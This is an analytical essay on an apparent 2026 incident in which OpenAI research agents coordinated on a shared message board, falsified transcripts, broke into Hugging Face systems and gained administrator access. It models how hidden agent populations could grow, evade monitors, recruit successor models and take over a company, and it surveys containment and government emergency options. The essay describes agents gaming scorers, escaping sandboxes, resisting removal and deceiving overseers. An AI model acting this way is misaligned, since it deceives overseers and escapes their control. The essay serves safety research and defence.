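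### What the agents falsified, and for whom

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7 per cent, showed an action or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the method, but they caution that more extensive falsification would also have been harder to spot.

Many more agents were interested in tampering than managed it. A strict search found clear interest in at least 20 per cent of the transcripts, and looser criteria put the figure at about 50 per cent. Some agents apparently crashed their own runs while experimenting. Others accepted a high risk of failing their own task so that the group could learn from the result.

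Agents also tried to change existing entries, because many had seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to count it against them. The investigators saw no successful change by the end of their study period on July 13, but they could not rule one out. Over the following six days, agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 partly false transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. One possible explanation is that the agents' tools returned something false and the logs recorded it accurately, in which case a person reading the logs would still be misled.

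The agents intended to deceive a machine. In the transcripts, reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. The clearest examples were bland, misleading labels on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. But no agent tried to inform people either, though between three and six considered it.

The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can and will falsify records to get a better score, but weaker evidence that they would try to hide from the people in charge. The distinction between falsifying records for a score and hiding from people may not last, because companies increasingly use automated systems to decide what people look at.

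In another 2026 incident, an agent did alter a record that people were reading. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's account of a test in which an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project. When its submission was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

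### How far the message board sustained itself

Notes on the board led to more notes, because each useful one gave the next agent a reason to stay and add its own. Posts could also overcome an agent's reluctance. One agent paused because it recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few others read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join.

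But agents on the board could only recruit agents that OpenAI had launched. Participation rose from 53 agents after three hours to 76 after six, and reached about 1,200 only after OpenAI started further batches on July 10 and 11. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report any agent starting another. The launches correspond to the fertiliser in the lake equation, which is added from outside. Activity on the board fell sharply once many runs ended on July 12.

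The board also kept agents' notes after their runs ended. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had introduced. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found access material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control of the repository.

Agents had been leaving each other messages in this repository since May. OpenAI engineers erased those messages when they rebuilt the repository on July 6 after an outage, without appreciating their significance. Evaluations resumed the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 19 hours of the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

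OpenAI says these agents had trained while the first board existed. The habit survived the deletion of the notes, so it was probably also stored in the model's weights. Ending it for good would have required retraining or withdrawing the model as well as cleaning the repository.

It is less clear whether removal got harder as the board grew. More participants found more credentials, and by July 13 they had administrator access to the repository. But heavy use by agents had also caused the outage that led engineers to investigate the first board. This is a balancing feedback, although it took nearly eight weeks to have any effect.

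The board therefore reinforced itself, but only while OpenAI kept launching agents. If the launches had stopped and later resumed, the material left on the board could have restarted the activity. The board would have come closer to sustaining itself if agents had been able to launch other agents, or if falsified results had impressed OpenAI enough to make it launch more.

### Was it only bad incentives and lax security?

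Columbia professor Vishal Misra called the security around the tests extremely lax. He also told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded communication. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When it reviewed one of the training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result.

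Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board. After an alert on June 27, the staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI had also left off the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. In later tests, its usual product settings reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

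Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence therefore seems fair, but better security may not be enough. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Reducing the tendency a hundredfold would help a great deal, but if the same factor applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the incident.

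If Misra's explanation is correct, the incident is more relevant to self-reinforcing feedbacks. OpenAI's training process unintentionally rewarded break-ins because it scored the result and nobody noticed how the agent had obtained it. Each reward made the next break-in more likely. Here the first feedback operates without deception, since misbehaviour is about as likely to go uncaught when nobody reads the record as when the record is false. The model needs no malice or wish for freedom, so the dispute over the word "rogue" has little bearing on whether the behaviour would persist.

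The critics are probably right about how the incident began. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the incident a major warning shot, which is compatible with the critics' view.

### When a model helps to make the next one

A reproduction number can also describe how an unwanted aim spreads from one model to the next:

reproduction number = successors a model influences × chance that each takes up the aim × chance that reviewers miss it

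Suppose a model produces training data for three successors, each successor has a 50 per cent chance of taking up the model's aim, and reviewers miss the aim in 80 per cent of those cases. The model then passes its aim undetected to an average of 1.2 successors. If this reproduction number stays above 1 in later generations, the aim spreads. If the reviewers are copies of the first model and let every case through, the number rises to 1.5. If independent reviewers catch half of the cases, it falls to 0.75, and the aim eventually dies out.

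A model might also influence its successors through its behaviour in training. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an online essay, describes a process it calls motive reinforcement. When a model's output expresses the motive behind a rewarded action, training strengthens the motive along with the action. The essay presents this as a way for well-meaning models to keep their values through intensive training, but the same process could preserve bad values.

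A model might even do this deliberately. For example, during training it might think one answer is correct but that the training process expects another. It might then give the expected answer, reasoning that this will prevent training from making it less honest. A model with an aim that its developers don't want could protect that aim in the same way.

Developers who came across this hypothetical episode would find it hard to interpret, because training rewards the expected answer and the model might have given it without trying to protect its honesty. But a model that gives an answer it believes is wrong in order to stay honest has still made its training record less accurate.

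The episode also would not show that an aim had reached a later model. Developers could test for this by training two otherwise identical models, one with such episodes and one without, and comparing how they behave.

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind the Hugging Face incident on July 25, along with models derived from it. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the model might otherwise have influenced released models, for instance by generating their training data.

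The investigation itself shows how people can end up relying on AI models to oversee AI models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis.

The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Any shared habits of reasoning would have been less of a concern with a model from another company, though it might have made just as many ordinary mistakes.

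### What breaks the loops

Models' written reasoning was one of the most useful sources of evidence in the Hugging Face case. Agents that tried hard to falsify their actions described their plans openly in their reasoning, and a search of the transcripts found no attempt to disguise that reasoning. But developers can't count on this indefinitely. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI experiments on models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which make monitoring harder.

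Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could increase the second, and so could training on text that other models produced. Pachocki acknowledges that the two abilities are imperfect measures, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. If so, the ordinary practice of training new models on older models' output could weaken oversight even if no model has an unwanted aim.

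Records that agents can't reach are less likely to deteriorate in this way. Some agents in the July incident deleted or edited the logs they could find, but the transcripts that investigators later read came from elsewhere, so the tampering achieved nothing. Records held by another organisation are safer still. OpenAI confirmed its link to the break-in partly by matching credentials in its agents' files to ones that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

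Outside investigators can find things that a company has missed or would prefer to play down, but only if they get enough data. Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts. By their second visit they had about 285, which covered only around 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. They discovered the falsified transcripts on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public might never have learned of the falsification. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say the account notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

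OpenAI has greatly extended its monitoring since the incident. In August it began requiring automated monitoring of reasoning for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers: probes of a model's internal activity, review of its behaviour by another model, automated investigations, and finally a human response.

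Layers of oversight help most when they fail for different reasons. Four independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of cases would together miss about one in 600. If all four shared a weakness that let 5 per cent of cases through, perhaps because they ran on closely related models, they would together miss at least one in 20.

A company could estimate how many falsified records its reviewers miss by planting false records and counting how many they find. Suppose it plants 100, and the reviewers find 60 of those and 30 real falsifications. If real falsifications are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real ones and 20 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because agents that falsify records have a reason to make them hard to find. The test is more useful for tracking change. If reviewers found 60 of the planted records one year and 40 the next, oversight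 would be weakening, even if they found the same number of real falsifications in both years.

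## Working out what the feedbacks do in combination

Hidden agents might run on an AI company's own computers while copies of them run on hijacked machines elsewhere. Suppose each agent inside the company starts an average of 0.7 new agents there before people remove it, and each copy outside starts an average of 0.6 new copies outside. Both numbers are below 1, so each population would die out on its own. But an agent inside could also start copies outside by smuggling out weights or a password, and a copy outside could start agents inside by breaking in.

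| | New agents inside | New copies outside |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent inside causes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Each copy outside causes | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Start with 100 agents in each place. The next generation inside is 70 from the agents already there plus 40 from the copies outside, or 110. Outside, it is 40 plus 60, or 100. The generation after that has 117 inside and 104 outside, then about 124 and 109. Whatever mix the population starts with, its growth soon settles at a factor of about 1.05 per generation. Mathematicians call this factor the largest eigenvalue of the table, and it serves as the reproduction number of the two populations together. For a table of this size there is a formula:

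0.65 + √(0.05² + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 1.05

Here 0.65 is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.05 is half the difference between them. If each agent causes only 0.3 agents in the other place, the factor is about 0.95 and both populations die out.

Following a single agent shows where the extra growth comes from. An agent inside the company and all the agents descended from it without leaving total 3.3. Together they start 1.3 copies outside. Those copies and their descendants outside total 3.3, and they start 1.3 new agents inside. The population grows because one agent inside has led to more than one new agent there. With links of 0.3, it leads to only 0.75.

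Cutting either link completely would lower the combined number to 0.7. Stopping the agents inside from starting any others there, with both links still open, would lower it only to 0.8. For small percentage cuts, however, reducing reproduction inside has more effect than weakening one link by the same percentage. Growth would stop if reproduction inside fell by just over 14 per cent, whereas a single link would have to weaken by more than 25 per cent.

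The company's security team might correctly report a reproduction number of 0.7, and defenders elsewhere 0.6, but both would be wrong to conclude that the agents were dying out. Nobody has measured any of the four numbers for real agents.

There is some evidence that the links can exist. In the July break-in, agents running at OpenAI gained control of machines at Hugging Face. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines there, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. But the models directing the fleet ran at OpenAI, so the fleet could not have survived outside on its own. In the other direction, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had left files on outside services for other agents at OpenAI to pick up.

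### From a hidden deployment to control of a company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the break-in, described in August 2026 how several feedbacks could combine inside an AI company. In her scenario, some AI agents first establish a rogue deployment, which means they run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. They compromise the systems that might detect them and draw newer models into the group. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the rogue group controls the company's operations and the development of its next models. By then, governments and armies might also depend on the company's models.

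Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, by about February 2027. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she adds the condition that companies do not dramatically improve their security before then. Her forecast is about the ability to take the first step, and she does not predict a takeover by that date.

| Step | Feedback it relies on | Evidence up to December 2026 |
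|---|---|---|
| Covert deployment inside the company | Copying, with compute the company pays for | Partial |
| Compromised detection | Corruption of oversight | Partial |
| Newer models drawn in | Aims and notes passing from one model to the next | One limited case |
| Work handed over | Dependence | Strong, but rogue agents did not cause it |
| Control of the company | All of the above together | None, so this is conjecture |

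On the first step, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR published the report before the July incident and expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

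OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes something close to a foothold. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over the company's software repository and created a user account there that would outlast their runs. They kept control until the repository failed on July 4. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about, and by July 9 an agent had found another way to reach the internet through the same software. Cotra thinks these agents lacked the permissions to start agents of their own, but that the agents that gained wider access on July 19 may have had them.

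The evidence on the second step includes the records that agents falsified in July, mostly to fool an automated scorer, and a test in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models, which do their hard thinking in writing, would find it very difficult to do the same.

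The evidence for the third step comes from one unfinished project. Some of the July agents with impossible tasks built altered, easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, but by July 13 they had not managed to replace the originals with them. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' notes and, by Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, got the altered programs loaded. So a later model continued an earlier model's scheme. But it found the notes on its own, and nobody has reported agents altering a new model's training so that it would cooperate.

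The steps also affect one another's likelihood. Suppose that each time the company finishes a new model, hidden agents have a 20 per cent chance of recruiting it, and people have a 20 per cent chance of finding the agents first. The agents then have a 50 per cent chance of recruiting a model before anyone finds them. If they have already damaged the monitoring, so that people have only a 5 per cent chance of finding them each time, their chance of recruiting a model first rises to 80 per cent. An assessor who estimated the chance of recruitment without considering the damage to monitoring would miss most of that difference.

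### What the sequence leaves out

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026) is useful for checking Cotra's sequence because it covers similar ground from a different starting point. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour. Its map collects routes to loss of control for a highly capable AI system that a company uses to do AI research and that is prone to scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't want). The central worry is that such a system passes its goals on to its successors.

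Under Apollo's assumptions, Cotra's first step is unnecessary. The company has already given the system compute, access and the job of helping to build the next model. The system could therefore influence that model without launching any unauthorised agents, and a search for rogue deployments would find nothing.

Apollo also assumes a lasting goal, whereas Cotra has to explain where one comes from. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and their runs ended. Cotra suggests that agents with impossible tasks might start a hidden group to help them cheat, and that the group might gradually start trying to preserve itself. That seems possible, since groups that neglect their own survival would tend to disappear, but no one has observed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

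The agents would also have to get other AI systems to work for them after the hidden deployment and before recruiting newer models. Apollo Research has warned elsewhere that AI systems could become users of other AI systems inside a company, in self-reinforcing loops outside human control. In July, agents gave each other assignments but did not launch each other. Gaining permission to launch agents is therefore worth treating as a separate step, and a company can restrict that permission.

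Apollo's map covers only routes in which the AI system carries out the harmful actions itself. Unlike Cotra's sequence, it therefore includes the company's decisions to buy more compute and hand over more work only as background, though those decisions may be what keeps the loop going.

### Why agents inside need less to survive

Agents outside a company have to earn or steal enough to pay for compute, and keep finding new machines. They also fall behind as companies train better models. Agents inside a company can use compute that the company buys for its own purposes, and the company keeps building better models that might join them. In the lake equation, the compute and models that the company supplies are outside input.

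Suppose the company's ordinary launches add ten agents to a hidden group in each generation. With a reproduction number of 0.7 and no link to the outside, the group settles at about 33 agents. If there are also copies outside, with links of 0.3 in both directions, the total settles at about 233, with 133 inside and 100 outside. These links are too weak for the two populations to persist without new launches. If the launches stop, the combined population shrinks by 5 per cent per generation and takes about 15 generations to halve.

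The compute used by such a group might not stand out inside a company. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents running on a small fraction of a company's machines. At the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs' business agents used, 1,000 agents would cost $133,000 a day. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their three-person investigation used about $400,000 of model access in six days, so the 1,000 agents would cost about as much per day as two such investigations. Outside the company, the agents would have to find about $49 million a year to cover the same cost.

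The research group EleutherAI has tried to quantify the combined effect of these feedbacks. *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides the work that AI does in building new AI into cooperative work, which helps to improve oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes future systems harder to oversee. In the model, some cooperative work turns uncooperative by accident ("leakage"). Uncooperative work also reproduces itself and develops ways to evade monitoring.

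A simplified version of the calculation shows how these effects build on each other. Suppose 6 per cent of new cooperative work leaks, and people find and fix 28 per cent of all uncooperative work, values close to EleutherAI's. Leakage alone would keep the uncooperative share at about 4 per cent. If uncooperative work also reproduces as readily as cooperative work, the share rises to about 13 per cent. In EleutherAI's full model it reaches about 25 per cent, mainly because evasion grows and people fix a smaller proportion of the uncooperative work.

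In that model, halving leakage or tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the share below 10 per cent, the level that EleutherAI treats as high-risk. Fixing known problems faster helps less. A sixfold increase in speed would also keep the share below 10 per cent, but even unlimited speed would leave it at about 8 per cent because nobody can fix undetected problems.

The 25 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption, false today, that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI counts it that way because it expects more misbehaviour to do so in future. If only a tenth does, the uncooperative share is around 1.5 per cent. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* accepts that uncooperative models and traits are not currently viable without human help. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting an outcome. Its treatment of leakage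 also supports Cotra's emphasis on what happens inside companies, where a supply of new agents and models can maintain a population that would otherwise shrink.

### What could hold the growth back

Larger populations of agents are easier to notice. Suppose every 100 agents lower the combined reproduction number by 0.01 because they set off more alerts. A population that starts with a reproduction number of 1.05 then stops growing at about 500 agents. It does not disappear, because below that size detection is too weak to shrink it.

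The July agents were eventually detected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool noticed unusual identity-related activity on July 19, and that OpenAI found evidence against its own agents the next day. According to Cotra, the agents' activity had been very conspicuous after they gained administrator access to the cluster they ran on, but she thinks this could easily change. When agents attacked Hugging Face, they took turns to avoid getting in each other's way, and limiting their traffic to avoid alerts would have been about as complicated. She also thinks the agents would probably have planned around human reviewers if the paper describing the test had mentioned them instead of an automated scorer.

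Detection can also weaken without any effort by the agents. If alerts depend on the share of activity that looks strange, and the company doubles its legitimate agents, the population in the example could grow to 1,000 before it stalled. Slow detection also gives a population more time to grow. Twelve days passed between the first messages on the July board and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible, long enough for a population that doubled every two days to grow 64-fold.

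Low observed misbehaviour doesn't prove much either. EleutherAI ran its model many times with different assumptions, and 35 per cent of the runs ended well. That share was 60 per cent among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much to AI development as people do, and 29 per cent among runs in which it was higher. For every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the level in the good run.

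Conflict might limit a population of agents if they compete for machines or expose each other. Some of this happened in July, when agents described by Wijk and colleagues failed to coordinate and fought over shared resources, and one backed out of a risky experiment that would have helped the others. But the agents also invented ways to manage disputes, with orders to hold or stop and named owners for shared tools, and most agents complied.

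Copies of one model are poor checks on each other because they tend to make the same decision. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of alerting people, the chance that at least one would do so is 70 per cent. That falls to one in 1,000 if they all always decide alike. The real figure is somewhere in between, and in July no agent alerted people. Conflict between agents is more likely when a group contains models from different companies, though a company that runs mostly its own models will rarely have such a mixture. Conflict could also make matters worse if competing groups took over machines faster to keep them from each other.

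Defenders have AI systems too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but safety filters meant to stop attackers blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It succeeded after switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

Patel argues that independent open-weight models could help monitor the leading companies, since a model with a different origin is more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts this because she expects open-weight models to be much less capable than the systems they would have to watch. Both points seem right. The model most able to understand a rogue group's work is often closely related to the agents in it, and so may be less likely to report them. Cotra adds that rogue agents could plant instructions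 for the AI systems that investigate them. People might mistake the resulting sabotage for one of the many ordinary errors those systems already make.

Alarm after an incident can slow the whole process, including the supply of compute and new models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some model work and delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. Platformer reported that the investigators' report renewed debate over whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of frontier model development. The pause was temporary, and alarm can keep slowing the process only if it recurs whenever the danger returns.

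It can also lead to the wrong response. OpenAI withdrew the research model behind the attack, so neither outside investigators nor its own researchers could run it. Cotra regards this as a loss, because experiments on the model could have shown what caused its behaviour. She also warns that companies may respond to each discovery by withdrawing the model and trying a slightly different training method until they no longer see the problem. Suppose 20 of 100 training methods produce a model with an unwanted aim, and tests expose 15 of them. Dropping those 15 reduces the share of bad methods from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. But the tests miss the five that remain, so any further warning would have to come from another source.

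In July, the agents attacked another company, which noticed and published what had happened four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Agents that only used their developer's spare compute and influenced its next models would have no outside victim to report them. Cotra therefore thinks the July attack may have been the clearest warning people will get, even if later agents do far more damage.

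## Estimating what it would take to regain control

If an AI company stopped launching agents, any that had already escaped would keep the files, money and hijacked machines they had collected. The loss of control would end only if those resources ran out or somebody removed them. Regaining control might take much more effort than preventing the escape, just as a lake that shows hysteresis is harder to restore than to protect.

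Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is impossible. In the first, people have to contain the AI system and then neutralise it. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience immediately, to limit what an AI system could attack. Which case applies depends largely on what the agents have stored and who can access it.

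### Five stores and who could empty them

Copied weights are the hardest thing to account for. Whoever runs the computer holding a copy can delete it in minutes, but the developer can't recall a file that has left its network, or detect it until someone runs it. Logs of large outgoing transfers would help a little. If they show three transfers big enough to hold the weights, at most three copies left by that route, though each could have been copied again since. Nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone. Watching for people or agents running the model would be more practical, since few places have the hardware that large models need.

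Banks can freeze money in accounts they know about, often within days, and the companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can block particular wallets. Nobody can freeze bitcoin without the key to the wallet. Suppose 100 agents share $1 million and each spends $150 a day. The money would last 67 days. If the authorities froze 90 per cent of it, the remaining $100,000 would last the 100 agents less than a week, but a single agent could keep running on it for nearly two years. Freezing money therefore shrinks a population quickly without necessarily ending it. Investigators can watch the balances of known wallets, but for accounts under false names, the best sign that the money has run out is that the agents stop paying for things.

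The owner of a hijacked machine can wipe it in an afternoon, but then has to change every password stored on it. When thousands of owners have to do this, the cleanup can take years. The evidence that it is finished is a lack of visible activity, which is weak evidence if agents can stay inactive. A surviving copy with a 10 per cent chance of doing something visible each day would go unnoticed for 30 days only about 4 per cent of the time. If it had only a one in ten chance of being active on any given day, and the same 10 per cent chance of doing something visible when active, it would go unnoticed about 74 per cent of the time.

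Only the developer can deal with successor models that agents have altered. It would have to go back to the last model from before the interference and redo the work since then. A company that finished a new model every three months and discovered the problem after a year would have to discard four models. It could return to the earlier model only if it had kept the old versions and recorded which model produced which training data. No test can yet prove that an unwanted aim is absent, so the developer would have to rely on those records more than on the new model's good behaviour.

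Employers and governments would have to reduce human dependence on AI, which takes as long as hiring and training people. For the insurer described earlier, that is more than a year. The yearly one-day drill makes dependence the easiest store to check.

Agents can also use one store to refill another. Agents with money can rent machines, and agents on hijacked machines can steal money and passwords. Clearing one store at a time gives agents a chance to rebuild it from the others.

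### How OpenAI contained the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI had to clear two of these stores, machines and weights, and it owned most of both. It first tried rebuilding the software repository in early July, but staff left the model in service, and its agents were soon back on the internet.

The second attempt began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, according to OpenAI's timeline. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a cluster of machines. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, staff would have stopped the agents about two hours before they were recorded reading the secrets.

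In the first hours of July 20, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The agents could still issue themselves new administrator passes with a key they had obtained, so OpenAI also started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, and at first blocked all outgoing network access from the affected research workloads.

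By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all known work using the model's family and locked down the weights. On July 28, it announced that the model was deactivated, encrypted and off limits to researchers. The next day, it shut down another saved version from the same family that it had missed because hardly anyone was using it. OpenAI also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

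This was close to a best case, since the models ran on the company's own hardware and nobody has reported that they resisted the shutdown. It still took ten days from the alert to find the last known version. Tracing the effects outside the company took longer. On July 28 OpenAI knew of four accounts on other services that agents had used in the incident, and a few more from other tests. By late October, after a much broader review of its models' activity, it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

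OpenAI also interrupted the work that might have produced more such agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, while staff used smaller runs to check models' behaviour and test the safeguards.

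In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming on October 1, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Containing the July model had left in place some of the conditions that let a model get out.

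### Botnets that outlasted their takedowns

Botnets provide the closest record of removing hostile software from other people's machines. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries took over the web addresses it used to fetch instructions, and its creators abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after that takeover. They found no visible effect from the national centres set up to help people clean their computers.

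Estimates of Conficker's peak vary, but if it started from five million machines, a fall to one million in six years means an average infection lasted about 3.7 years. If copies of an agent survived that long, each would need to start only one successor in that time to keep the population from shrinking.

Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, shows that a takedown can work well and still not last. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. They used its own update system to send infected machines a file that uninstalled Emotet that April. But criminals still had the program, and in November 2021 they began installing it again through machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled.

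Emotet's return is a fairly close precedent for AI agents, because surviving weights could restart a population just as surviving code did. The method used to remove Emotet applies less well. Police could order all the infected machines to clean themselves because the machines obeyed Emotet's servers, but only agents that depend on one company's model have a similar weak point. Defenders might try posting false orders to stop, because most of the July agents obeyed such orders from one another. However, those agents had also begun signing their messages, which would make this harder.

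Conficker's long survival is probably too pessimistic a guide for agents that run a large model on the machine they occupy. Conficker's victims had little reason to remove the abandoned worm because it did nothing they could notice, but the owner of an expensive AI chip would notice somebody else using it. Conficker is a better comparison for copies that keep only small files on weak machines and send their queries to a model running elsewhere.

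### What governments could do in an emergency

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied both preparation and last resorts. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, which is another form of the problem of stores. They want developers to rehearse how staff escalate an alarm and to prepare containment measures, and they suggest that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory.

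Some governments have begun preparing for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a Chinese guide to emergencies involving generative AI, issued in September 2025. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack, and did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies working out who was responsible as a key need. The delay was realistic, given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents in July.

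*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers the extreme case of an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer looked for measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

| Option | Reach | Side effects | Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | About 150 to hit a tenth of the world's land hard | Ruined power grids and communications, possible nuclear retaliation | May not be viable |
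| Withdrawing the routes that carry internet traffic | Nearly the whole internet, if almost all the largest network companies act at once | Severe disruption of finance, infrastructure and public safety | Very hard, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| Shutting down the servers at the root of the domain name system | Most address lookups would fail after about a day | The same | More tractable, but an AI could use numerical addresses |
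| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Most traffic, if people disable 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables | The same, with some regions possibly cut off | A complete shutdown is infeasible |
| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up the AI's computing power | Wherever they can spread | Might be impossible to stop afterwards | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI | Wherever it can spread | Might itself escape control | Speculative |

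Vermeer rates the two AI tools as more likely to work than the other options, since defenders could give hunter/killer AI whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But an AI system independent enough to win might also be too independent to control. Vermeer concludes that no existing option is reliable, so people should concentrate on preventing loss of control and on agreeing plans with other countries beforehand.

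The internet options also contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet. Suppose a shutdown stops all copying for two weeks. If defenders keep removing copies fast enough that each lasts six days on average, about 10 per cent remain at the end. If the shutdown slows removal to a quarter of that rate, 56 per cent remain, and they can start spreading again when the connection returns.

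Vermeer's pessimism applies only to this extreme case. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better if people knew where the AI was running. That is a strong reason to act while an AI population is small enough to locate.

### Would the warning signs come early enough?

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also sets out five warning levels above a normal level of zero.

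| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about one indicator |
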